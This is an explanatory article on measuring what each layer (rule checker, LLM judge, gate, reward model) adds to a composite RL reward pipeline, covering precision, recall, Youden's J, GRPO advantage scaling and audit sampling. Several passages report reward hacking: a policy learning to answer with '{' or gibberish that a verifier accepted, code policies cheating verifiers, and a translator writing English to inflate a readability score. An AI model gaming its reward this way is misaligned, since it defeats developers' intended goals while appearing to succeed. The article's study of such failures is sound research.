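# Measuring what each layer adds to a composite reward pipeline

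## What is a composite reward pipeline, and what can a layer contribute to it?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure assigns that output a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For language models, the reward traditionally comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. Much recent work on reasoning instead uses a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs the generated code against unit tests. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

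A composite reward pipeline is the set of components that together turn a response into the reward for training. Developers combine components because one program seldom grades everything well. A layer is any one component that a developer can add or remove. Some layers are verifiers, which use rules, tests or a model to decide whether a response is correct. Others are judges (language models that grade a response, with or without a reference answer or a list of criteria), reward models, or filters, which remove data from training without scoring it. Each layer takes computing time and introduces its own errors, and it may or may not improve the trained model.

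### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and each response it samples during training is a rollout. A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO estimates the expected reward for a prompt by averaging the rewards of several rollouts for that prompt, so it doesn't need the second large network that PPO, an older method, uses for this.

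Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one iteration into four steps. The policy samples a group of G rollouts for a prompt. The pipeline gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout stands above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

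Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout i, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Finally, a gradient step makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct but the checker accepts only two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two accepted rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update therefore pushes the policy away from the third correct rollout. Had the checker accepted it, all three correct rollouts would have received +1.29 and the five wrong ones −0.77. A single grading error changes the advantage of every rollout in its group. The effect is largest when nearly all the rollouts get the same reward: if all eight are wrong and the checker accepts one, that one gets +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)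 describes the underlying bias towards questions on which the rollouts vary little, which comes from dividing by the standard deviation.

A layer that adds the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages, because the group's mean rises by that amount too. For example, *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models for clinical decisions, sums a rubric score, a format reward and a reward for correct tags. Once all the rollouts in a group have the right format, the format reward cancels out of the advantages. If all the rollouts in a group have the same total reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient.

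### Why pipelines grow

Checkers that compare a final answer with a reference mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on mathematical problems. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 responses that another rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker had most often rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Such errors deprive training of useful signal as well as misdirecting it. Early in one of their training runs, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts, while language-model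 annotators found none for 35%. Both groups responded by having a language model recheck the answers that the rules reject.

Unit tests tend to fail in the opposite direction, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs that the tests omit. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.30% of the samples that an extended suite rejected, although only about half of those samples proved wrong on inspection. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tests that a language model had written to repair weak suites. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the known correct solution. The study therefore first ran each new test on the correct solution, and used a judge to decide whether the test blocked the exploit in question. About half of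 the judge's claims of success were right. Each repair was reasonable on its own but added another component with an error rate.

Some pipelines are composite from the start because different parts of the task need different graders. In instruction following, for example, code can count words but cannot assess style. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared graders on pairs of responses in which one response broke a constraint. Code alone picked the better response in 60.6% of pairs when the constraint concerned length, format or keywords, and in 13.2% when it concerned style or content. A reasoning model alone picked the better response in 31.5% and 48.1% of pairs, respectively. Assigning each kind of constraint to the grader that suits it gave 61.3% and 48.1%.

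### How layers combine

A layer can review another layer's rejections, as in the hybrid verifier of Huang and colleagues. A rule-based checker grades every response, a language model grades only those the checker rejected, and the pipeline accepts a response if either accepts it. The model can turn a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse, so any new error it makes rewards a wrong answer. This order also saves computing time, because the model doesn't grade responses the checker has accepted.

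A gate accepts a response only if both layers accept it. Peng and colleagues give each response a score of 0 or 1 for the constraints that code can check and another for those that need a model. They consider two ways to combine the scores, one of which is to multiply them. Adding a gate can only withhold reward from responses that would have received it, so any new errors are rejections of responses that deserved reward.

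In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues instead averaged the two scores, so a response that satisfied only one half earned 0.5. This is a weighted sum with equal weights. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses an adjustable weight to combine a reward for the final answer with a judge's score on a rubric. In any such sum, credit from one layer can make up for failure in another, whether or not the designer intended it. *V-Rubrics* limits this with a veto that removes both kinds of credit if the response commits a fault the rubric lists as a pitfall.

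Adding different kinds of scores together has caused problems. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that naively blending a reward model's continuous score with a checker's verdict tended to destabilise training. In its alternative, the checker sets the range and the reward model ranks responses within it. Rejected responses score between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1−β and 1+β. If α + β < 1, no rejected response can outrank an accepted one. *VeriGate* (2026), which combines a final-answer verifier with a model that scores individual reasoning steps, found a fixed weighted mix of the two less effective than a design that uses the step scores only under a condition set by the verifier.

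Multiplying rewards extends the gate to graded scores. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a verifier's reward by the score of a discriminator, a model that measures how closely a response resembles human demonstrations. A wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks, and the designer has no weight to tune. In one programming task, where the policy easily learned to cheat the verifier, adding the two scores still rewarded cheating that the discriminator had detected, while multiplying them reduced the reward to zero. In bug fixing, the two methods did about equally well.

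Unlike all of these, filters assign no score. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops every group whose rollouts all have the same reward. This changes which rollouts are in the training batch but not their rewards.

### Counting a layer's errors

Any grader that accepts or rejects can err in two ways. A false positive is a wrong response that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Tao and colleagues ran several graders on 750 responses to mathematical problems with answers that are hard to check. For one of them, the rule-based Math-Verify library, the rates they publish imply these counts:

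| | Correct response | Wrong response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 149 | 6 (false positives) | 155 |
| Checker rejects | 237 (false negatives) | 358 | 595 |
| Total | 386 | 364 | 750 |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct (149 of 155, or 96.1%). Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts (149 of 386, or 38.6%). The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts (6 of 364, or 1.6%). Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.386 − 0.016 = 0.37. A perfect grader has a J of 1 and an uninformative one has a J of 0. A grader with a negative J accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones. In the analysis of Rad and colleagues, training improves the policy if J is positive and degrades it if J is negative.

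The denominator matters when reading published figures. The 38.5% that Xu and colleagues found is the share of rejected responses that were correct. The matching figure in the table is 237 of 595, or 39.8%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, which in the table is 237 of 386, or 61.4%.

Precision and J can also rank graders differently. On the same responses, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM with a low acceptance threshold had a recall of 91.7% and a false-positive rate of 46.4%. Its precision was 67.7%, far below that of the rule-based library, but its J was higher, at 0.45. Precision also depends on the share of responses that are correct, which was about half in this set. If only a tenth had been correct, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of 18%. The share of correct rollouts changes as the policy learns,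 so a layer's precision can change during training even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which responses are correct. In practice, researchers judge this with an oracle reward, the reward a trusted grader would give, which they use for measurement but not for training. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader and found that it agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Choosing the standard also means deciding what to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached by faulty reasoning is a false positive if the designer meant to reward sound reasoning.

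### Three meanings of "contribution"

A layer's contribution may mean its effect on which responses the pipeline accepts. To measure this effect, one grades a stored set of responses with and without the layer and compares the verdicts. For example, the hybrid verifier of Huang and colleagues raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98% on most of their datasets. Counting changed verdicts doesn't show whether the layer improved them, though, since the defective repair tests in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* would also change many verdicts.

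They may also mean that the layer changes the noise in the final reward, which is the gap between the whole pipeline's output and the oracle reward on the policy's current rollouts. A layer that grades well in isolation may leave the noise unchanged if another layer already catches the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues tracked this gap by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and comparing the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. In a run with a verifier that outputs a verdict without written reasoning, the gap never exceeded 0.004.

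Or they may mean that the layer changes the trained policy. In the main comparison of Huang and colleagues, adding an off-the-shelf language model behind the rules raised average benchmark accuracy from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. This is the meaning that matters, because people use the policy after training, not the reward pipeline. A layer that doesn't improve the policy only adds overhead, however accurate its verdicts are.

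One of the three can change without a matching change in the others. The same group fine-tuned its language-model verifier on labelled verdicts. On the responses that the rules had rejected, precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the policy trained with the original verifier. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a robotics case in which a layer changed the reward but hardly affected the outcome. The reward multiplied a verifier's estimate of success by a visual reward model's score. In a drawer task, two training runs with this product succeeded in 56 and 52 of 64 trials, and two with the verifier alone succeeded in 55 and 53.

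Even if only the policy matters in the end, measuring the other parts is useful, partly because it takes less compute. Each training run of Huang and colleagues occupied 32 high-end processors for about three days, while regrading a few thousand stored responses takes a small fraction of that. Training runs also vary by chance. In another task in *CriticHack*, two runs with the same reward ended at 63 and 57 successes out of 64, a wider gap than most layers could be expected to produce.

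The less demanding measurements also help explain the more demanding one. Adding the fine-tuned verifier to the rules raised benchmark accuracy only from 55.0 to 55.6, which on its own would suggest that the layer is harmless but of little use. But after about 450 iterations, the training reward rose while the oracle reward fell. The rollouts showed that this happened because the policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct.

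## How does one layer change the precision and recall of the whole pipeline?

A layer can only change the verdict on responses that reach it. A judge that reviews a checker's rejections cannot affect the answers the checker accepted, so its accuracy on an ordinary test set is a poor measure of what it adds. Its conditional precision and recall are better measures because they count only the responses that earlier layers pass to it.

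### A running example

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 rollouts, 400 of them correct. A rule-based checker accepts 344 correct rollouts and 3 wrong ones. Its recall is 86%, the average that Huang, Zeng and colleagues found for checkers of this kind. As in their hybrid verifier, a language model judge then reviews the 653 rejected rollouts. It accepts 28 of the 56 correct ones and 13 of the 597 wrong ones.

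| | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Recall | False-positive rate | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 344 of 400 | 3 of 600 | 86% | 0.5% | 0.855 | 99.1% |
| Judge, on the rejections | 28 of 56 | 13 of 597 | 50% | 2.2% | 0.478 | 68.3% |
| Checker and judge | 372 of 400 | 16 of 600 | 93% | 2.7% | 0.903 | 95.9% |

Testing the judge separately on all 1,000 rollouts would have made it look better. If it also accepted 340 of the 344 correct rollouts and 2 of the 3 wrong ones that the checker accepted, its recall would be 92% and its precision 96.1%, compared with 50% and 68.3% on the checker's rejections. Recall is lower on the rejections because the correct answers that reach the judge are the awkward ones. Precision is lower mainly because correct answers make up only 8.6% of the rejections, compared with 40% of all rollouts.

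*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conditional precision on real responses. A symbolic checker and a GPT-5.5 judge graded the same 997 responses to math problems. The checker rejected 829, and the judge accepted 127 of those. One author examined 40 of these disagreements without seeing either verdict and could settle 34. If the sample is representative, about 87 of the 127 (68%) were correct answers that the checker had failed to match or answers it had compared with a faulty reference. The other 40 or so were the judge's mistakes.

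The reason for the checker's rejection largely predicted which grader was right. When the checker rejected an answer because it could not parse it, the checker was wrong in 21 of 22 cases. When the response had no final answer in the required box, the judge was wrong in 8 of 9 cases, each time because it gave credit for reasoning that stopped before reaching an answer. On these figures, sending the judge only the parsing failures would keep about 72 of the 87 justified acceptances and only 3 or 4 of the 40 mistaken ones. The samples are small, but this change would take little work because the checker already records why it rejects a response.

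The kind of problem also made a large difference. On AIME competition problems, whose answers are integers, the judge accepted 2 of the 244 responses that the checker had rejected. On NuminaMath problems, whose answers take many forms, it accepted 125 of 585. The judge's position in the pipeline matters too. It rejected only one of the 168 responses that the checker accepted, so using it only to screen those responses would have changed almost nothing.

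### When does reviewing rejections help?

Let TPR and FPR be the pipeline's true-positive and false-positive rates before the new layer, and let FNR = 1 − TPR. Let t be the share of correct responses reaching the new layer that the layer accepts, and f the same share for wrong responses. If the layer reviews rejections, a fraction FNR of all correct responses reaches it, so it raises the true-positive rate by FNR × t. A fraction 1 − FPR of all wrong responses reaches it too, so it raises the false-positive rate by (1 − FPR) × f. The change in J is the difference:

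$$\Delta J = \mathrm{FNR}\cdot t-(1-\mathrm{FPR})\cdot f$$

In the running example this is 0.14 × 0.5 − 0.995 × 0.0218, or 0.048, which matches the rise from 0.855 to 0.903.

Setting the change to zero gives the break-even rate, the largest share of wrong responses that the judge can accept without lowering J:

$$f^{*}=\frac{\mathrm{FNR}\cdot t}{1-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If the judge accepts half of the correct rollouts that were rejected earlier, accepting about 7% of the wrong ones (0.07 / 0.995, or 42 of 597) cancels the gain in the pipeline's J. A judge that accepted 10% of the wrong ones would still tell right from wrong fairly well, with a J of 0.40 on its own inputs, but it would reduce the pipeline's J from 0.855 to 0.826. This happens because the judge reviews only 56 correct rollouts that it could recover, but 597 wrong ones that it could accept by mistake.

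The better the checker, the smaller the share of wrong rollouts the judge can accept before it lowers J. If the checker's recall were 98%, this break-even rate would fall to 1%. The judge in the example accepts 2.2% of the wrong rollouts it receives, so it would lower J even though the judge itself hadn't changed. A developer who improves the checker's rules should therefore measure the judge again.

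Equivalently, J rises exactly when the precision of the newly accepted responses exceeds the share of correct responses in the whole batch, which is easier to check. This is because each correct response that the layer adds raises the true-positive rate by one over the number of correct responses in the batch, and each wrong one raises the false-positive rate by one over the number of wrong responses. In the example, the precision of the new responses is 68%, well above the 40% share of correct responses in the batch. The judge would break even if it added 28 correct and 42 wrong responses, a precision of exactly 40%.

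This form requires labels only for the new acceptances and a rough estimate of how often the policy is right. For the checker and judge that Wang and colleagues compared, about 68% of the new acceptances were correct. J could fall only if more than 68% of all the responses were correct, which would require more than 400 of the 702 responses that both graders rejected to be correct.

Even if adding the judge raises J, it may not belong in the training reward, because the policy may learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark, uses a language model to review the failures of its rule-based verifier when scoring models. It uses the rules alone when the verifier supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, to avoid this kind of reward hacking.

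### When does a gate help?

A gate sees only the responses that the pipeline has accepted so far. It removes a share 1 − f of the wrong ones, which lowers the false-positive rate, and a share 1 − t of the correct ones, which lowers the true-positive rate:

$$\Delta J = \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-f)-\mathrm{TPR}\cdot(1-t)$$

Suppose a developer adds a second judge as a gate to catch the 16 wrong rollouts that now earn reward. The gate rejects 12 of them, along with 19 of the 372 correct rollouts. By most standards this is a good grader, since it catches three quarters of the errors and wrongly rejects about 5% of the correct answers. Precision rises from 95.9% to 98.9%. But the false-positive rate falls by only 2 points, from 2.7% to 0.7%, while recall falls by 4.75 points, from 93% to 88.25%, so J drops from 0.903 to 0.876. To break even on J, the gate could have rejected no more than 8 correct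 rollouts.

A gate with the same two error rates can be worthwhile behind a weaker layer. For example, a unit-test suite might accept 380 of 400 correct programs and 80 of 600 wrong ones. The gate again removes 19 correct programs but now removes 60 wrong ones, which raises J from 0.817 to 0.869. As a rule of thumb, a gate raises J when the share of wrong responses among those it removes exceeds their share in the whole batch, here 60%. Wrong responses made up 39% of those removed (12 of 31) behind the checker and judge, and 76% (60 of 79) behind the unit tests.

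Published measurements show the same trade-off. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues built, in stages, a verifier for university-level proofs and tested each stage on 94 proofs held out from its training data. They report the share of wrong proofs that the verifier rejects, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Stage | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | J |
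|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.277 |
| + training on the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.328 |
| + reward for the explanation as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 0.382 |
| + more expert-annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 0.366 |
| + more correct proofs in training | 81.4% | 77.0% | 0.584 |
| + eight passes that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 0.644 |

The extra annotations raised the verifier's rejection rate for wrong proofs by 7.7 points but lowered its acceptance rate for correct ones by 9.3, so J fell slightly. The annotated proofs were difficult and mostly wrong, and the verifier trained on them rejected too often. Adding about 1,200 correct proofs, made by models repairing faulty ones, more than reversed the loss. Error detection alone would have been a misleading measure, because it improved with the annotations and worsened when the correct proofs were added.

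Only the final stage acts at grading time, as a gate, since the other stages change how the verifier learns. The gate removed about 35% of the wrong proofs that would otherwise have passed and 2.5% of the correct ones, which raised J by 0.06. The test had only 94 proofs, so the 2-point loss in recall amounts to fewer than two proofs.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea of rejecting a proof as soon as any check finds a flaw. The most effective version checks the whole proof first, then progressively smaller parts. On 1,000 competition proofs graded by humans, it cut GPT-5-mini's acceptance of correct proofs from 91.7% to 85.0% and raised its rejection of wrong proofs from about 66% (inferred from the paper's summary scores) to 81.6%. J therefore rose by roughly 0.09.

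Some of the measured recall loss in that experiment came from errors in the human labels. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that the human graders had marked correct and GPT-5-mini had rejected. The model had found a critical error that the graders missed in 10 of them and a minor error in 6, and its objection was baseless in only 4. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The measured recall loss therefore depends on the labels as well as the gate, and labels that are too lenient inflate it most when the gate is strong.

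### Why precision moves during training

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable components, gives a formula for how precision changes with the policy's success rate. The odds that an accepted response is correct equal the odds before grading multiplied by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. For the checker in the running example, this ratio is 0.86 / 0.005, or 172. Multiplying the initial odds of 400 to 600 by 172 gives about 115 to 1, which matches the 344 correct acceptances and 3 wrong ones. Adding the judge reduces the ratio from 172 to about 35.

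If the error rates stay fixed while the policy's success rate changes, precision moves as follows:

| Share of rollouts that are correct | Precision, checker alone | Precision of the judge's new acceptances | Precision, checker and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.1% | 14.5% | 64.7% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 26.4% | 79.5% |
| 40% | 99.1% | 68.3% | 95.9% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 92.8% | 99.3% |

J is the same in every row, but when 5% of rollouts are correct, more than a third of the rewards go to wrong answers, and six out of seven rewards that the judge adds are mistakes. Correct rollouts are this rare on hard problems and at early checkpoints. A precision figure from a late checkpoint therefore overstates a layer's precision earlier in training, and comparing two layers by precision is fair only if both graded rollouts from the same policy on the same problems.

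The error rates won't stay exactly fixed either. The comparison of AIME with NuminaMath suggests that a judge's acceptance rate varies with the form of the answer, and a policy that learns to write answers in the expected form will leave the judge fewer wrongly rejected answers to recover.

### Layers that make the same mistakes

Multiplying the layers' error rates gives the pipeline's error rate only if the layers' errors are independent. In the running example, the checker misses 14% of correct rollouts and the judge, tested on all rollouts, misses 8%. If these misses were independent, the pair would miss 0.14 × 0.08, or 1.1%, and recall would be 98.9%. Actual recall is 93%, because the checker also misses 28 of the 32 correct rollouts that the judge misses. Assuming independence would have put the gain in J at about 0.10, more than twice the actual gain of 0.048.

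Gates have the mirror image of this problem. Suppose two judges each accept a share f of wrong responses, and their verdicts on wrong responses have a correlation of ρ. If the first judge has accepted a wrong response, the chance that the second accepts it as well is

$$f_{\text{cond}} = f + \rho\,(1-f)$$

If each judge accepts 20% of wrong responses (f = 20%) and their errors are uncorrelated, the second judge lets through 20% of the first one's errors, and the pair accepts 4% of wrong responses. With a correlation of 0.4, the second judge costs the same to run but lets through 52% of the first one's errors, so the pair accepts 10.4% of wrong responses.

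A related formula, which statisticians use for correlated samples, converts a panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. For k judges whose errors have a mean pairwise correlation of ρ̄,

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent votes nine models from seven developers provide. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The mean correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges gave 1.96, and at this correlation no number of judges could exceed about 2.6.

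Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72.0%, and its best single member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate voting schemes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real panel and an independent one.

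The correlation between judges varies from panel to panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving five small open-weight models two prompts each, and had them choose the better of two responses. The mean correlation was 0.206, which gives 3.51 effective votes. They caution that the effective vote count describes how much the judges duplicate one another and doesn't predict how often the majority is right. For example, on 400 pairs that all the panels graded, the ten small judges had 3.75 effective votes and a majority accuracy of 60.3%, counting ties as errors. Three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

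Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in that study. Leading models had a mean correlation of 0.42 when they came from different companies and 0.40 when they came from the same one. Pairing a leading model with a small one lowered the correlation to 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but raised majority accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small judges' errors were more independent but also much more frequent.

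Repeated passes by one model overlap even more. If the eight passes of Kong and colleagues had been independent, each accepting 81.4% of correct proofs, only 19% of correct proofs would have passed all eight, but 79.4% did. This overlap makes it practical to require all eight passes to accept a proof, but it also limits how many wrong proofs the rule can catch. Independent passes would have let through almost no wrong proofs, while the real ones let through 15%.

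### The effective weight of a layer in a summed reward

The formulas so far apply to layers that accept or reject. When a pipeline adds scores, designers usually express each layer's importance as a weight, such as 0.9 for a verifier and 0.1 for a judge's style score. These weights can be misleading under GRPO because it rescales the total reward within each group of rollouts.

Write the total reward as a weighted sum of the layers' scores $r_k$ with weights $w_k$. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of layer k's score within the group, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ that of the total. Ignoring the small constant ε, the advantage of rollout i is

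$$A_i=\sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}\,z_{k,i}$$

where $z_{k,i}$ is layer k's score for the rollout, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group. The effective weight of a layer is thus its nominal weight times the spread of its scores, divided by the spread of the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a related result: if the layers' scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between a layer's reward and the advantage equals the layer's share of the total standard deviation.

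Suppose the verifier accepts four of eight rollouts, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the judge's have a standard deviation of 0.1. With nominal weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the verifier has 45 times the judge's influence instead of nine times. If the verifier accepts all eight, its standard deviation is zero and only the judge affects the advantages. If the judge then gives four rollouts 0.70 and four 0.72, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as when the verifier alone scores an evenly split group. A nominal weight of 0.01 for the judge would give the same result. As the policy improves and more groups become uniformly correct, the judge determines a growing share of the updates, even if the designer meant it as a minor correction.

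When one layer's scores vary more than another's, training can raise that layer's score at the other's expense, as a translation experiment in *MO-GRPO* shows. The reward was the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for how easy the Japanese text was to read, and the readability score varied more. Under GRPO, the readability of Llama-3.2-3B's translations rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. Ichihara and colleagues then rescaled each score within the group before adding them, which gives the layers equal spread. With this change, the judge preferred the trained model's translations in 68.8% of comparisons.

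In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at nearly the same method from a different starting point. They point out that summing the rewards before rescaling them discards information. With two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better rollout passes one more test than the other or two more. GDPO rescales each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales again across the whole training batch. In five runs on a tool-use task with a small Qwen model, it raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

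Their experiments also show that a reward's nominal weight may matter little. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems within a length limit and varied the weight of the length reward. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 points with either algorithm. The model clearly exceeded the limit more often only when the weight was 0.25. Staying within the limit was much easier than solving the problems, so the policy learned it first regardless of the weight. Giving the length reward only for correct answers, which makes correctness a gate for that part of the sum, worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

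Separate rescaling has its own drawback, because it gives a layer whose scores hardly differ the same spread as one that separates right from wrong. In *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GDPO on a similar task averaged 13.4% accuracy, compared with 25.8% before training and 39.0% after training with an ordinary weighted sum, although 97.8% of its answers met the length limit. Rescaling each reward separately without GDPO's final step across the batch gave 38.8%, so separate rescaling alone doesn't explain the low accuracy.

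The step across the batch can enlarge updates. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives the effect for a single reward. If only M of the B groups in a batch contain any variation, the step multiplies their advantages by √(B/M), so those advantages double once three quarters of the groups have become uniform.

DVAO, Jiang and colleagues' alternative, reached 42.2% in the same comparison. It gives more weight to layers whose scores vary more, on the assumption that variation carries information, whereas MO-GRPO removes that extra weight. DVAO's formula is the ordinary GRPO advantage multiplied by a factor of at most 1, which shrinks when the layers disagree about a group. The layers keep the same relative influence as in the weighted sum, so if a judge is the only layer whose scores vary within a group, it still determines the whole update for that group.

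## How can the noise in the final reward be estimated without a complete answer key?

In the running example, we know which of the 1,000 rollouts are correct, but during training nobody does. A run can produce hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and a trusted grader that was easy enough to run on all of them would make a better reward than the pipeline. The pipeline's false-positive and false-negative rates must therefore be estimated from a labelled sample, from graders that are easier to run, or from both.

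### A gold-labelled audit

The method with the fewest assumptions is to draw rollouts at random and collect gold labels for them, which are labels from a trusted grader, often a person. Sampling acceptances and rejections separately helps, because either can be rare. If the policy solves only 5% of its problems, the checker and judge in the running example accept about 7% of rollouts, so a simple random sample of 800 would contain only about 57 acceptances to check for false positives.

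Suppose the same pipeline grades 100,000 rollouts, of which 40% are correct, and accepts 38,800 of them. An auditor labels 400 acceptances and 400 rejections, then scales each sample up to the group it came from:

| | Found in the sample | Estimated number in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, wrong | 16 of 400 | 1,552 |
| Accepted, correct | 384 of 400 | 37,248 |
| Rejected, correct | 18 of 400 | 2,754 |
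| Rejected, wrong | 382 of 400 | 58,446 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 1,552 / (1,552 + 58,446), or 2.6%, with a 95% interval of about ±1.2 points. The estimated false-negative rate is 2,754 / (2,754 + 37,248), or 6.9%, ±2.9 points. Both are close to the true rates of 2.7% and 7%. Without the scaling, the same labels would give 4.0% and 4.5%.

Accuracy figures from an audit sample can mislead when they are not scaled to the full set of rollouts, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) shows. Two annotators labelled 5,556 rollouts, which Xin had selected by the form of the answer and by whether several rule-based checkers agreed. Exact string matching was right on 75.9% of them and a looser match on 89.5%. Over all 199,984 rollouts, the two checkers accepted 24.7% and 26.0%. If the looser match accepts everything that the exact match does, they disagreed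 on only about 1.3% of all rollouts. The accuracy gap in the audit sample was as large as 13.6 points because the sample contained a far larger share of disagreements than the full set.

The number of labels depends on the rate and on the precision required. To estimate a rate p to within h at 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{h^2}$$

For a false-positive rate of 2% and a margin of 1 point, this gives 753 responses. All of them must be wrong responses, because the false-positive rate is calculated only over those. If 60% of rollouts are wrong, a simple random sample needs about 1,250 rollouts. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample size.

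If a checker accepts none of n wrong responses, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 500 answers to mathematical problems, in which a rule-based checker produced 52 false negatives and no false positives. The false negatives were correct answers, so at most 448 answers were wrong, and the checker's true false-positive rate could still be 0.7%.

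The same audit shows why the choice of denominator matters. A language-model verifier produced 168 false positives and 81 false negatives, which Cai and colleagues report as 33.6% and 16.2% of all 500 answers. At least 81 answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the false-positive rate was at least 40%. By the same reasoning, the false-negative rate was at least 24%. Youden's J was at most 0.04 for any possible split of the 500 answers into correct and wrong, so the verifier was barely informative.

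An auditor can use somewhat fewer labels by sampling more heavily where a model is least sure of the answer. The estimate stays unbiased if every rollout has a known, non-zero chance of selection and the auditor weights each label by the inverse of that chance. The saving may be small. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports simulations in which uniform sampling had only about 8% more variance than the best possible allocation.

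### Rollouts for the same prompt are not independent

The intervals above assume that rollouts are independent. But rollouts for one prompt answer the same question, often in the same form, so a checker that fails to parse one correct fraction will probably fail on the next. The formula that converts a panel of judges into effective votes also applies here, with the rollouts for one prompt in place of the judges. With eight rollouts per prompt and a correlation of 0.53, the formula's divisor, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is 1 + 7 × 0.53, or 4.71. An audit of 800 rollouts from 100 prompts therefore carries about as much information as 170 independent rollouts, and its intervals should be more than twice as wide as the simple formula suggests.

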